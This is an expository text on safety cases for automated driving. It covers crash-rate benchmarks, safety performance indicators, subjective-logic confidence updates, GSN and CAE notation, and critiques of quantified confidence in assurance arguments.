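A crash count depends on what the analyst treats as a failure. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from Atlanta in October 2026. A speeding car hit an SUV, crossed the road and struck a Waymo car that had stopped to avoid it, and two people in the speeding car alleged serious injuries. Waymo includes such crashes in its comparison regardless of fault. This is fair as long as the human figures also include crashes regardless of fault, but the Atlanta crash is almost no evidence of how well the software drives.

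Assessors may also need to know what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that checks the driving software's plans and intervenes if one looks dangerous. In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only the number of failures, an assessor can't tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad find that even an assessor who tries to use such coarse data cautiously may become dangerously overconfident.

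Detailed logs don't fully solve this. If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. To find out, the developer has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation. Road evidence can then depend on the simulator again, and therefore on C3.

The human benchmark is just as important. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles, which is 90% below its benchmark for human drivers there (6.71) but would be only 66% below its Phoenix benchmark (1.95). The result also depends on two defensible adjustments to each benchmark. Waymo accounts for the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes.

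The results of the comparison by Teoh and colleagues vary widely by city. Carrier Management (2026) lists them as 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The 35% and Waymo's 90% for San Francisco are compatible, because they cover different years and Teoh and colleagues include crashes without injuries, but each figure on its own gives a very different impression of the same fleet.

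An analyst can also mistakenly compare rates that use different units. Police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the rate of 1.9 makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

The average human driver is a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A safety case could instead require the vehicle to match a sober, attentive driver, as Waymo does in its collision avoidance tests. But nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so this benchmark has no reliable crash rate. Drivers of newer cars are a usable substitute. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than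 the overall population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the choice of benchmark made little difference in that study.

### Indicators tied to claims

Crashes accumulate too slowly to show a developer that a particular claim has become false. A live safety case therefore uses safety performance indicators, which come from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a specific claim and given a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has evidence against that claim. Favarò and colleagues base Waymo's acceptance criteria on such indicators and describe the period after deployment as one of "continuous confidence growth".

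Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened. Leading indicators measure conditions that tend to come before them. For the pedestrian example, with invented thresholds, they might be:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Pedestrian collisions per million kilometres | 1 | Lagging |
| C1: the test scenarios cover the ODD | Share of traffic situations that match no scenario | 2% | Leading |
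| C3: the simulation predicts road behaviour | Share of hard stops that take over half a metre more than the simulator predicts | 5% | Leading |

If the brakes wear faster than expected, the third indicator can show within days that C3 needs attention, long before the fleet has driven far enough for a change in collisions to be detectable. C2 is about simulation results, so the developer would recheck it with each software release.

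Indicators can also be wrong. Herd and Heinemann describe a proposal by Ratiu and colleagues for "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the indicators are adequate. In a safety case without grades, an indicator can only refute its claim or leave it unchanged, so a year without a violation has no formal effect on the argument, although it should give the developer more confidence.

### Updating a safety argument while the vehicle drives

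Herd and Heinemann's 2026 method uses indicators to update the opinions of subjective logic, which divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Their update rule is

new opinion = ¬ω(SPI) ⊠ (ω(claim) ⊕ ω(SPI)).

Here ω(claim) is the current opinion on the claim, and ω(SPI) is an opinion on whether the indicator stayed within its threshold during a short window of observations. The operator ⊕ is cumulative fusion, which adds new observations to old ones and so reduces uncertainty. The operator ¬ swaps belief and disbelief in the indicator. The result acts as an objection to the claim, and the refuting operator ⊠ moves belief in the claim to disbelief in proportion to the strength of that objection.

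Suppose C3 starts with the opinion used earlier, and the developer compares ten hard stops with the simulator's predictions. For this illustration, each stop that takes too long counts as one violation:

| Opinion on C3 | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ten stops | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| No violations | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
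| Three violations, fusion only | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Three violations, full rule | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.62 |

The three violations count twice, once as ordinary observations and once as an objection. Herd and Heinemann chose this rule so that violations have an immediate effect and good performance builds confidence gradually. They acknowledge that the rule departs from Bayesian updating.

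The order of events therefore matters. Belief in C3 ends at 0.99 if the bad window comes before a hundred clean ones, but at 0.75 if it comes after them, even though the evidence is the same. In the second case, the vehicle needs another 158 clean windows to get back to 0.90. This makes the updated figure useful as an alarm, but an assessor should not read it as the probability that C3 is true.

Herd and Heinemann tested the method on a system that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites. They ran the software in a driving simulator and updated one claim, about the detector's performance. For every frame, a monitor calculated the share of nearby cones that the detector missed and recorded a violation if that share was half or more. Each window consisted of ten frames.

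In the main scenario, the detector got several cones wrong, probably because some hid others from view. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. By the end, both belief and uncertainty were lower than at the start. In a segment without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night-time segment left considerable uncertainty because it produced too little evidence.

These results show that the rule behaves as Herd and Heinemann intended, but not that its confidence figures are accurate. The threshold is very lenient. A detector that missed four cones out of ten in every frame would never cause a violation, so confidence would keep rising, even though the original claim rested on a detector that found 96% of cones. The method also treats each window as independent evidence, although consecutive frames often show the same cones from almost the same place. Herd and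 Heinemann plan to address this dependence in later work.

The method would be harder to use on a real road. The simulator has the position of every cone, but a car that misses a cone usually has no record of the miss. To find missed cones, the developer would need another source, such as a second sensor or people who review the recordings, and that source would also make mistakes.

Herd and Heinemann suggest that operators could respond to falling confidence by restricting where the vehicles drive, adding human oversight or retraining the detector. To avoid overreacting to brief drops, an operator could act only after a drop has lasted for a set time. Waiting makes sense for an indicator about cones, but a developer may prefer false alarms to a delay if the indicator is about missed pedestrians. Because evidence gets old, Herd and Heinemann also propose increasing the uncertainty of a claim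 when no new observations arrive. Under such a rule, C3 would gradually lose its grade if the developer stopped comparing the simulator with the road.

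## How does the approach compare with Goal Structuring Notation?

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) can express almost everything in a CAE safety case, but its standard addresses confidence through a second argument about why readers should trust the first, rather than through grades. This second argument is optional, and most safety cases still mix the two. Researchers have also added grades to GSN diagrams.

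Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in the early 1990s. Like Adelard, they drew on Toulmin, and they also borrowed from methods that state software requirements as goals. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation for safety engineers.

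### The elements of GSN

GSN has six core elements:

| GSN element | What it contains | Nearest equivalent in CAE | Pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | Claim | The simulation predicts road behaviour |
| Strategy | A description of how lower goals support a higher one | Argument | Argue from performance in simulation |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | Evidence | Report on the 60 paired tests |
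| Context | Information that defines or limits a goal or strategy | No separate element; the author puts it in the claim or the accompanying text | Definition of the ODD |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | A claim marked as assumed | The vehicle runs the simulated software release |
| Justification | The reason for a goal, its wording or a strategy | Part of the argument, or a side claim in Assurance 2.0 | The fleet has driven too little to measure the collision rate directly |

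Two kinds of arrow connect them. A solid-headed arrow shows support, and a hollow-headed arrow attaches a context, assumption or justification.

A GSN strategy resembles a CAE argument, but it only describes the approach, whereas a CAE argument explains why the subclaims are enough. Under the standard, adding a strategy doesn't change the claims or the structure connecting them. The diagram still means that the lower goals, if true, are sufficient to establish the higher one. To explain why they are sufficient, an author has to use a justification, which is a statement with no evidence beneath it.

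### The pedestrian case in both formats

In CAE, with the side claim from Assurance 2.0, the running example looks like this:

```
Top claim: within its ODD, the vehicle meets the limit on pedestrian collisions
  Argument: good results in simulation carry over to the road
    Side claim: C1, C2 and C3 are together sufficient
    C1: the test scenarios cover the ODD
      Evidence: comparison of the catalogue with recorded traffic
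    C2: the vehicle meets the criterion in simulation
      Evidence: results of the simulation runs
    C3: the simulation predicts road behaviour
      Evidence: comparison of physical and simulated tests
```

In GSN, it might look like this:

```
Goal: the vehicle meets the limit on pedestrian collisions
  Context: definition of the ODD
  Context: the limit is one collision per million kilometres
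  Strategy: argue from performance in simulation
    Assumption: the vehicle runs the simulated software release
    Justification: the fleet has driven too little to measure the rate directly
    Goal C1: the test scenarios cover the ODD
      Solution: comparison of the catalogue with recorded traffic
    Goal C2: the vehicle meets the criterion in simulation
      Solution: results of the simulation runs
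    Goal C3: the simulation predicts road behaviour
      Solution: comparison of physical and simulated tests
```

The CAE version is more explicit about whether the three subclaims are enough, because the side claim has its own line, needs its own evidence and can have its own grade, such as the 0.95 used earlier. In the GSN version, the justification explains why the developer turned to simulation, but no element addresses whether C1, C2 and C3 leave anything out. A GSN author can fix this by replacing the justification with a link to a goal elsewhere that has its own supporting argument, which then serves the same purpose as a side claim.

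The GSN version is more explicit about the conditions under which the argument holds. A context applies to everything beneath it, and nothing beneath it may contradict it. If the ODD includes roads with a limit of 80 km/h, a reviewer can see that a simulator study that stopped at 50 km/h doesn't adequately support C3. In the CAE version, C2 and C3 don't mention the ODD, so the reader has to remember that they must hold throughout it. Assumptions also apply to everything beneath them, so the GSN version shows that the whole argument depends on the software release. If the developer has installation records, a subclaim supported by them would be better than an assumption.

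GSN also has detailed rules for dividing a large case into modules. Suppose a supplier built the simulator and maintains the argument for C3. The developer can cite that argument with an "away goal", which repeats the supplier's claim and names the module that supports it. By doing so, the developer also asserts that the supplier's context is consistent with its own, so a mismatch would again be visible if the supplier had validated the simulator only up to 50 km/h. A "contract" module can record how the supplier's claims support the developer's, which makes it easier to change suppliers without rewriting the main argument. The three basic elements of CAE have no equivalent, though Bloomfield and Rushby's reusable theories serve some of the same purpose.

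### A separate argument about confidence

In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues objected in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* to safety cases that mix claims about the system with claims about the quality of the evidence. People who write such cases tend to include anything that might bear on safety, so the cases are often long and rambling, and readers can easily miss their weak points.

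They proposed splitting the case into two arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts, and shows how the design deals with each hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument despite its "assurance deficits", gaps in knowledge that rule out complete confidence.

A black square called an assurance claim point marks each place where the two arguments meet. The square can go on three kinds of link:

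- between a goal and its subgoals, where the confidence argument has to show that the subgoals are enough
- between a goal or strategy and its context, where it has to show that the context is appropriate and trustworthy
- between a goal and its evidence, where it has to show the same about the evidence

Version 3 of the GSN standard adopted these squares and also allows them on elements that refer to a document, such as solutions and contexts, but it doesn't provide for them on goals. A GSN confidence argument therefore covers one step or one document, whereas the grade of 0.90 for C3 reflects every doubt beneath that claim.

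Under the strict 2011 rule, the main diagram of the pedestrian case would contain only C2, which is about the vehicle. C1 is about a set of test scenarios and C3 is about a simulator, so both would move to the confidence argument. A strict Assurance 2.0 case looks much the same, with C1 and C3 as side claims.

Moving the claims doesn't have to change the result. If the claims are independent, an assessor could multiply the grades for C1, C3 and the side claim to grade the step from simulation to the road at 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77. Multiplying by 0.97 for C2 gives 0.746, as before. But a reader who looks only at the main diagram now sees the claim with the highest grade and none of the others. Hawkins and colleagues expected the split to draw reviewers' attention to weakly supported parts of the argument, which will happen only if reviewers follow the squares to the confidence argument.

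Hawkins and colleagues expect most steps in a safety argument to be inductive, and the confidence argument has to show that these steps are good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps to be deductive instead. In practice, both approaches require the author to write down why C1, C2 and C3 are enough.

### What a confidence argument contains

A confidence argument about a step has three parts. For the step from simulation to the road, with the validation study as the example, they might be:

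1. There are grounds for believing that the step holds. Physical and simulated outcomes agreed in 57 of 60 paired tests.
2. The developer has identified the gaps in its knowledge. For instance, dummies don't turn back halfway across the road.
3. The remaining gaps are acceptable.

The developer can argue that a gap is acceptable either because unfavourable evidence probably doesn't exist or because the rest of the case hardly depends on the point. For example, recordings might show that pedestrians very rarely turn back in front of a car, or a separate emergency braking system might protect those who do.

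The confidence argument may thus include no numbers, but it still depends on matters of degree. The paper's template requires counter-evidence to be "sufficiently unlikely" and sensitivity to be "acceptably low", without giving a scale for either. Hawkins and colleagues accept that confidence can be quantified as the probability that a claim is true. But they argue that, unless the evidence is purely statistical, people must first reason in words about the sources of uncertainty. They treat quantification as optional, for those who find it useful.

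This order makes sense in the pedestrian case, because confidence arguments would show the different doubts behind the identical grades of C1 and C3. Grades are more useful when a case has a hundred claims and nobody has time to read every confidence argument before deciding where to start.

Confidence arguments can also grow without an obvious end. Part of the paper's insulin pump example is about whether a commercial word processor might have corrupted the design document. The argument is that nobody has reported such a fault and that tests of the pump would expose an error in the document. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a large case may not have room for a confidence argument at every link, and suggest prioritizing the links that matter most for reducing risk. Even a rough grade would help identify those links.

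### Challenges in version 3

The 2021 standard also lets reviewers add objections to the diagram. A dashed arrow runs from a goal or a piece of evidence to any element or link it challenges. If the challenge succeeds, a cross marks its target as defeated. The developer can challenge the objection in turn, so the diagram can record the whole exchange.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that reviewers can easily challenge the wrong thing. For example, the objection about dummies belongs on the link between the paired-test report and C3, because the report itself is accurate. If a reviewer attached the objection to the report, the developer might recheck the figures, which would not help. A reviewer who doubts that C1, C2 and C3 are together enough has to challenge the strategy, because GSN treats the support from several subgoals as indivisible.

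These challenges closely resemble the defeaters in Assurance 2.0. Both treat an element as either defeated or not, and GSN has no symbol for a moderately convincing objection. The standard's rules for challenges also don't specify how defeating an element affects the goals above it. Clarissa, the Assurance 2.0 software, withdraws support from every claim that depends on the defeated one, but a GSN author has to decide which higher goals lose support.

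### Grades work in either notation

Several of the methods for calculating confidence were designed for GSN. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaâniche used GSN diagrams for their belief model, and Loba and colleagues cite work that carries subjective logic opinions up through a GSN argument. The calculations need only claims, links and evidence, which GSN and Claim-Argument-Evidence both have.

But a GSN diagram doesn't contain everything these calculations need. If a goal has two strategies, the standard treats both as necessary. If a developer has two independent validation studies and either would be enough for C3, core GSN has no symbol to show this. The assessor has to add the information separately, because alternatives and necessary sources combine by different rules. A CAE diagram without further rules has the same gap.

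The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards body, maintains the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a common model for GSN and CAE. Software can use SACM to store a safety case as data and present it in either notation. OMG designed SACM to cover every concept in GSN, though not one to one, and to represent finer distinctions than GSN can.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) explains that SACM counts links as elements of the argument, while the GSN standard uses "element" only for the boxes. This difference bears on confidence grades because software that stores each link as a separate item has an obvious place to record doubt about a step, apart from doubt about the claims it connects.

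Adelard, which developed CAE, also contributed to the GSN standard and advertises its software as the most widely used commercial tool for GSN.

### Aurora and Edge Case Research

Published safety case structures for automated driving often use GSN or something close to it. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) credit Uber ATG, Uber's former self-driving division, with the first use of a safety case for self-driving cars. Their company, Edge Case Research, reviewed Uber's framework before Uber published it. Aurora bought the division in 2021, adopted the framework and later published the top four levels of its own argument in GSN.

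Aurora's top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) explains the five principles that support this claim: the vehicle is proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy.

Aurora selects the claims for each use from this framework. When a human operator sits in the vehicle, the case includes claims about hiring and training operators. For driverless operation, Aurora removes those claims and adds others, such as the claim that the vehicle can bring itself to a safe condition after a fault. Each claim has one owner, who makes sure its evidence is complete.

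In the framework Beuse and Lieu describe, a claim owner can report that the evidence for C3 is finished, but there is no scale for grading how strongly that evidence supports C3. They write about confidence only in general terms, such as the public's confidence in Aurora and its vehicles. Loba and colleagues add that Aurora's public diagram doesn't include the evidence, so outsiders can't grade the claims themselves.

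The three pillars of Edge Case Research's framework are "Live It Right", which concerns the organisation, "Engineer It Right", which concerns the design, and "Operate It Right", which concerns the vehicle in service. Wagner and Carlan published the top nine levels in GSN so that other developers could adapt them.

This framework addresses confidence in two ways. The first, "Live It Right", is an argument that the organisation has a sound safety culture, which is meant to give readers a reason to trust everything else. This confidence argument covers the whole company, so it would reveal little about whether a particular simulator is accurate. The second, safety performance indicators on individual claims, is more specific. If an indicator differs noticeably between testing and the road, the developer has to investigate, and the difference would be direct evidence against C3.

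Wagner and Carlan also use fault trees, diagrams that show how combinations of failures lead to harm, and assign a target or estimated frequency to each cause. These numbers describe risk and don't grade the evidence. Wagner and Carlan require every indicator to be within its limits when deployment begins, but acknowledge that confidence in the results is still low because there is little data. Without a grade, an indicator that has stayed within its limit for a week looks the same on the diagram as one that has done so for a year.

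### The requirement-based structure and SACE

Loba and colleagues drew ten requirements for a safety argument from the literature and from their experience with manufacturers and assessors, then built a GSN structure to meet them. The structure has separate arguments about the vehicle, the development process, legal compliance, conformance to voluntary standards, and the context an outsider needs to understand the case. The underlying model comes from a German project on automated trucks that travel between logistics centres.

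A further "soundness argument" is about the safety case itself. It covers which elements have assurance claim points, the reasons for choosing them, and how the separate confidence arguments add up to enough confidence overall. It can also include independent reviews and the search for defeaters. Loba and colleagues call an argument sound if experts judge that its remaining uncertainty is small enough, which is much looser than the logical definition.

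The structure currently records confidence in words. Grades would fit naturally in the soundness argument, and the paper mentions subjective logic as an example. But it doesn't discuss this argument in depth, and it leaves how to represent uncertainty in evidence to later research.

York's own *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers all kinds of autonomous systems and provides GSN templates for each stage of development. Claim points link the main argument to confidence arguments about, for example, the operating context and the list of hazardous scenarios. Many of the templates are for these confidence arguments because, according to the guidance, managing uncertainty is important in autonomous systems.

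The July 2026 version revised the verification template, and the revised template closely resembles the running example. To show by testing that a system meets a requirement, the developer argues that it passed the tests (C2), that the tests were sufficient for the operating context (C1), and that the testing was trustworthy, which includes showing that the test platform represents the real system well enough (C3). All of these are ordinary goals, so SACE doesn't strictly follow the 2011 rule that only claims about the system belong in the safety argument. Readers therefore see the doubts about the tests alongside the results.

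These templates also express confidence as further argument, without a grade. One goal for the operating context claims that the developer has "completely and correctly identified" the relevant operating scenarios, yet the guidance itself explains that nobody can list every scenario for an environment as complex as a city street. An assessor who had to put a probability on this goal as worded would have to choose one near zero, and would probably ask the developer to reword it. Without a grade, a validation report placed under the goal can make it look finished.

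### Does the structure encourage confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Her warning about confirmation bias led Waymo to add columns for limitations and rejected alternatives to its table. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* also lists her criticisms that authors often write the case after the design is complete, too late to influence it, and that they treat it as paperwork.

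The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 gives some support to these objections. The official review called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It found that the case had missed the key dangers and that a careful one would have prevented the loss.

The warning about confirmation bias applies to CAE as much as to GSN, since in both an author normally writes the top claim first and then looks for support. Grades might help a little, because an assessor who writes 0.90 has admitted some doubt, although one who wants the system to pass can give an inflated grade such as 0.99.

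Richard Hawkins, the author of *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* and first author of both the 2011 paper and SACE, replies that people need to use the existing notations better, and that new ones are unnecessary. In his method, the authors stop after each level of the argument and look for ways in which it could be wrong before they write the next. They have five possible responses to a challenge, which might work as follows in the pedestrian case:

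| Response | Challenge | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Rebut it | The simulated brakes are better than the real ones | Shows that the measured stopping distances match |
| Change the system or the argument | No scenario includes a person pushing a wheelchair | Adds such scenarios and runs them |
| Add a confidence argument | The traffic recordings may contain labelling errors | Explains who checked the labels and how |
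| Add an operational argument | Worn tyres would lengthen braking | Shows that the operator replaces tyres on schedule |
| Monitor for it | Pedestrians may start to behave differently around driverless cars | Has the fleet report situations that match no scenario |

Hawkins demonstrates the method on an insulin infusion pump. The first version of the argument covers low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. While looking for challenges, the authors find a report of allergic reactions to the pump's materials, so they add a fourth hazard before going further. Independent reviewers examine the case later. Hawkins would keep the defeated challenges on file in a separate view, so that readers can see what the authors considered and still follow the main argument.

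The reply is partly persuasive. No notation would have made a careless team find the Nimrod's faults, and looking for objections early gives the team time to change the design. But the method depends on the notation more than Hawkins suggests. It uses GSN's symbols for challenges and confidence arguments, and a newer symbol for operational arguments. A format with a visible place for objections makes it easier to notice when nobody has raised any.

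The pump example illustrates the method but doesn't test it. Hawkins plans to try the method on more complex systems and with independent developers. Other claims about these formats also rest largely on reasoning and experience. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) observe in *Safety Cases* that proponents have justified safety cases with theories such as Toulmin's and with plausible, common-sense arguments. The 2011 paper reports that safety arguments were clearer and shorter in preliminary experience, but gives no measurements.

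A direct comparison would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could plant the same faults in three versions of the pedestrian case and count how many reviewers found in each: CAE with grades, GSN with a separate confidence argument, and a table like Waymo's. One fault could be in the evidence for C2, to test whether a grade of 0.97 discourages reviewers from checking that evidence.

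## Can a calculated confidence figure be trusted?

Nobody has shown that a calculated figure for a top claim is accurate, either by experiment or by comparing such figures with later accidents. The 0.746 in the pedestrian example therefore can't justify putting the vehicle on the road. Many of the published calculations can also give absurd results. Defenders mostly reply that engineers should use the figures to compare arguments and find weak points, not as proof that a system is safe.

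### Twelve techniques and their counterexamples

The best-known critique is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), by NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway. It examines twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five of the techniques use Bayesian networks, six use belief functions or related theories, and one uses a weighted average. Only two came with any empirical test: Cyra and Górski's experiment with students, and a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate. Those experts had seen a presentation about it but had no data on how well it worked.

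Graydon and Holloway first reproduced each technique's published example, then changed the situation while keeping the original rules and similar inputs. This made it hard to blame an implausible result on misuse of the technique. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no example they could reproduce and the third had one that was unsuitable for varying.

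One counterexample concerns a technique by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee. For each judgement of the evidence, an assessor gives three values that sum to one: how far the evidence is sufficient, how far it is insufficient, and how much is uncertain. The technique then averages these values over all the hazards, with equal weights in its authors' example.

Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards. Formal proofs show that the design eliminates twenty of them, and each proof has a sufficiency of 0.80. A fault tree and test results support the claim that the last hazard is rare enough, with a combined sufficiency of 0.815. The sufficiency for the top claim is

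(20 × 0.80 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801.

Now suppose that someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so that the proof is worthless. Its sufficiency drops to 0.05, and the top claim gets

(19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765.

In another version, all the proofs are correct, but operating records show that the last hazard occurs far more often than the limit allows. The top figure again barely moves:

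| Situation | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the evidence is in order | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| One proof is worthless | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Operating records contradict one claim | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

Ayoub and colleagues set no exact threshold for acceptance, but they reject an argument whose uncertainty is very high relative to its sufficiency. All three versions pass that test, including the one with direct evidence of an uncontrolled hazard.

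Six of the twelve techniques let good evidence mask bad or missing evidence in this way. Multiplication is much more sensitive. Lowering C3 from 0.90 to 0.05 in the pedestrian example would cut the result from 0.746 to 0.041.

Multiplying confidence figures can make a good case look as bad as a poor one. Graydon and Holloway used Cyra and Górski's rule for necessary premises to assess a system with twenty hazards. They were certain that the developer had controlled four of them, and had very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about three. The technique gave "very low confidence" that the system was safe. It gave the same rating to a system where nineteen hazards were certain to be under control and almost nothing supported the claim about the twentieth, so no threshold could accept the first system and reject the second.

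The result can also depend on how the author divides the hazards. In the example with the worthless proof, an author could describe the nineteen other hazards with proofs as a single hazard. The average would then fall from 0.765 to 0.555, although the system and the evidence would be the same.

### Checking the logic first

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that their method would never reach the calculation in such cases, because reviewers checking the argument's soundness would not accept a claim with 0.05 confidence as true. They would have to stop and repair the safety case.

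This deals with the worthless proof only if somebody has noticed the mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that one weak subclaim among many still has little effect on the result in most methods, including theirs. If reviewers accept twenty claims as true, nineteen with a confidence of 0.95 and one with 0.70, the average is 0.94. A manager who sees only this average won't know about the weak claim, but would see it in a list of the twenty grades.

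Bloomfield and Rushby also no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts as a general method, partly because both give very low results for large arguments. Their new method estimates how many possible concerns about a claim its subclaims eliminate. The assessor can average the confidence in subclaims that cover separate parts of the parent claim, while subclaims that address the same concerns in different ways can reinforce each other. The assessor still multiplies the result by the confidence in the side claim. The figure for the pedestrian example could remain 0.746, because C1 and C3 serve as side claims in a strict version of the argument.

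With averaging, the result again depends on how the claims are divided. Two subclaims at 0.95 and 0.50 average 0.725. If ten subclaims at 0.95 replace the first one, the average rises to 0.909. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, since ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large campaign. Their objection holds for a divided test campaign, but subclaims about ten separate hazards could each have a complete proof.

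Weights would help more, because the result stays at 0.725 if the ten new subclaims together keep the original subclaim's half share. The assessor then has to justify the weights, and Graydon and Holloway found that the papers proposing averages over hazards contained no advice on how to do so beyond examples with equal weights.

### Claims that nobody wrote down

A calculation can't include a doubt that nobody has thought of. The usual safeguard is a claim that the list of hazards or subclaims is complete, but some techniques give that claim almost no influence on the result. In one example, Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng use a Bayesian network to calculate confidence in the argument that a system is safe because its developer has eliminated two hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell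 only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method would multiply the 90% by the confidence in completeness, giving about 0.1% in the second case. This result is much more sensible, but somebody still has to grade completeness. The 0.95 for the side claim in the pedestrian example is partly a guess about what the developer has overlooked. A developer who has never considered that the car might run a different software release from the simulator could easily choose 0.99.

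### Are the grades accurate?

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares confidence to trust in a weather forecast, which depends on how often past forecasts were right. Safety assessors have no comparable record, because accidents are rare, safety cases are usually confidential, and it may never become clear whether a claim such as C3 was true.

Graydon and Holloway suggest building such a record. If systems with higher calculated confidence did not have fewer accidents, the technique would not be measuring confidence. They also propose two tests that need no accident data: whether different people reach similar figures for the same argument, and whether different acceptable arguments for the same system produce similar figures.

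Poor calibration affects the final figure more than the order of the weak points. Suppose an assessor of the pedestrian case is consistently too confident or too cautious, so that every doubt should be twice or half as large:

| True size of the doubts | C1 | C2 | C3 | Side claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the recorded size | 0.95 | 0.985 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.867 |
| As recorded | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.746 |
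| Twice the recorded size | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.541 |

C1 and C3 are the weakest claims in every row, so the developer would still know which claims to work on. This supports using the figures to compare claims within one case. But the comparison fails if the error affects only one claim. An assessor who greatly underestimates the doubt about C1 may lead the developer to improve the simulator when the scenario catalogue is the bigger problem.

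*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries to make grades reproducible by using language models in place of the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting expert estimates. Reproducible grades are easier to audit, but they may all be wrong. Graydon and Holloway point out that a technique that always returned "medium" would be perfectly repeatable.

Dependence between subclaims is another source of error, and even well-calibrated assessors can miss it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that assurance arguments don't record these dependencies, so software can't derive them from the diagram. A ready-made network pattern won't include them either, so a person has to notice, for example, that C2 and C3 share a simulator.

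### Grading one's own case

The people who choose the grades often want the system to pass. If a company requires a confidence of 0.80 before release, the pedestrian case fails at 0.746, but raising C1 and C3 from 0.90 to 0.94 brings the result to 0.814. The developer can do this without new evidence, and a reviewer would find it hard to prove that 0.94 is too high.

Such a grade can result from confirmation bias rather than dishonesty. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Leveson makes a similar criticism of safety cases in general. Ayoub and colleagues hoped to reduce the bias by asking assessors how far the evidence was insufficient, as well as sufficient, but they supported this only with preliminary experience.

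Replacing personal judgement with a checklist can produce high confidence in untrustworthy evidence. Nair, Walkinshaw, Kelly and de la Vara proposed a technique that includes four questions about whether a hazard log is trustworthy: was the person who verified the log independent of its author, is the team's manager identified, do attendance records exist for hazard workshops, and is there information on the staff's competence? Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers whom everyone knows to be incompetent, but who work independently and keep good records. If one compiles the log and the other verifies it, the log could still earn very high confidence, because even information showing that the engineers are incompetent would satisfy the fourth question.

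An assessor from outside the company has less reason to grade generously. It would also help if the assessor graded C3 before seeing the developer's 0.90, which would be hard to ignore.

### What practitioners do

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The methods interviewees mentioned most often were peer review, searching for defeaters, and comparing the case with checklists. Barriers to using confidence assessment methods included the extra work, inadequate guidance, subjective results that were hard to interpret, and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted.

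*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that 13 of 19 interview participants viewed quantitative methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no clear opinion. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could provide useful inputs. Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory were each named by no more than two participants as a way of gaining confidence. The interviews are therefore good evidence that these methods are uncommon among the participants, but weaker evidence of how well they work.

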